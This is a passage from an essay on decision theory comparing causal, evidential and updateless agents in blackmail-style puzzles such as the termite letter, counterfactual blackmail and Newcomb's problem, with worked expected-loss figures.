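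After the release, CDT and EDT agents both pay, because paying loses them $100 million and refusing would lose them $150 million. The researcher can foresee this and releases the virus. An agent that chooses policies sees that the researcher won't release the virus against a refuser, so it refuses and loses nothing.

With a perfect predictor, a refuser never has to accept a loss that paying would have prevented. If the researcher instead misjudges payers and refusers equally often, refusing is still the better policy as long as he is wrong less than 40% of the time. But a refuser he mistakes for a payer faces a live virus, knows that $100 million would stop it, and loses $150 million instead. A homeowner who refuses the termite predictor never has to accept a loss that paying would have prevented.

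The three ways of comparing payers with refusers can be applied to this case and to Newcomb's problem as well:

| Who does better? | Termite letter | Newcomb's problem | Counterfactual Blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among everyone | refusers | one-boxers | refusers |
| Among people who have seen the same thing | payers | one-boxers | payers |
| Among people who have seen the same thing and whose hidden facts are the same | refusers | two-boxers | payers |

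UDT's recommendations match the row for everyone, EDT's match the row for people who have seen the same thing, and CDT's match the row that also holds hidden facts fixed. Isaacs and Levinstein remark that any sensible decision theory is optimal by its own standard, and that the best argument against one makes that standard look foolish. The termite letter does this to EDT, at least for people who share the intuition that paying is a waste. It doesn't do this to CDT. A similar argument against CDT would have to use one of the other two columns, and many of CDT's defenders aren't embarrassed by either.

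Refusing to pay the researcher doesn't prove that an agent is updateless either. Schwarz points out that an agent can be made to resist blackmail by changing what it cares about. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather ruin both itself and its blackmailer than submit, and blackmailers who can foresee that will leave it alone. To refuse the researcher, it would have to value its defiance at more than $50 million.

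Treutlein's uncertainty about being a simulation can have the same effect. A CDT agent that sees the virus might be the researcher's simulation. If it is, refusing could prevent the real release and save at least $100 million. If the agent is real, refusing costs an extra $50 million. It therefore refuses if it puts the chance of being a simulation above one third.

Choosing policies does not by itself produce all of UDT's recommendations. In what Soares and Fallenstein call Retro Blackmail, the researcher has the agent's original source code, and the agent can rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to deploy the virus. A version of CDT that chooses policies still pays. It believes its current choice can't causally affect a forecast based on its old code, so it expects the threat whatever it does and prefers to stay able to pay. It might even pay $49 million to stop someone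 from patching it to refuse. A UDT agent commits to refusing because its decision and the researcher's forecast are outputs of the same algorithm. An EDT agent would also commit if it had the chance, since committing is evidence that the researcher foresaw it.

### A prior that links paying with termites

Two updateless agents can also disagree about the termite letter. UDT refuses for every *p* below 1 if the chance of termites is the same under both policies. Suppose, however, that 1.1% of refusers have termites and only 1.0% of payers do, perhaps because nervous owners both pay such letters and have their houses treated more often. With a perfect predictor and the usual sums, the expected losses are:

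payer: 1.0% × $1,000,000 + 99% × $1,000 = $10,990

refuser: 1.1% × $1,000,000 = $11,000.

An updateless agent pays, for an expected advantage of $10, if she judges policies by the evidence they provide. She refuses if she judges them by their effects, because changing her policy would not get her house treated. The two standards lead to different choices once the gap between refusers and payers exceeds 0.099 percentage points, a difference that would be hard to rule out with real homeowners. A gap in the other direction would strengthen the case for refusing.

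The evidential agent avoids EDT's mistake when the letter arrives, but she makes the same mistake earlier, when she adopts a costly policy because it is a good sign about her house. Soares and Fallenstein say that paying has no impact on the scandal in their stock-market story, but paying could still be correlated with the scandal. Their example holds up because the sums are large. If payers have a 0.4% chance of a scandal, an evidential updateless agent would pay only if the chance for refusers were more than 66 percentage points higher. In the termite case, the payment is small enough that EDT goes wrong even with a mediocre predictor, but this also means that a slight correlation in the prior can change what this kind of updateless agent does.

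Self-knowledge could remove the correlation between being a payer and having termites, much as in the tickle defence. A homeowner who knows how often she has had her house treated learns nothing more about termites from being a payer. But an updateless agent judges policies by her prior, and if that prior dates from before she knew her own habits, she can't use that knowledge to remove the correlation. She would have to evaluate policies by their effects, or start from a prior in which being a payer is no evidence about termites, as the first condition of the full scenario requires.
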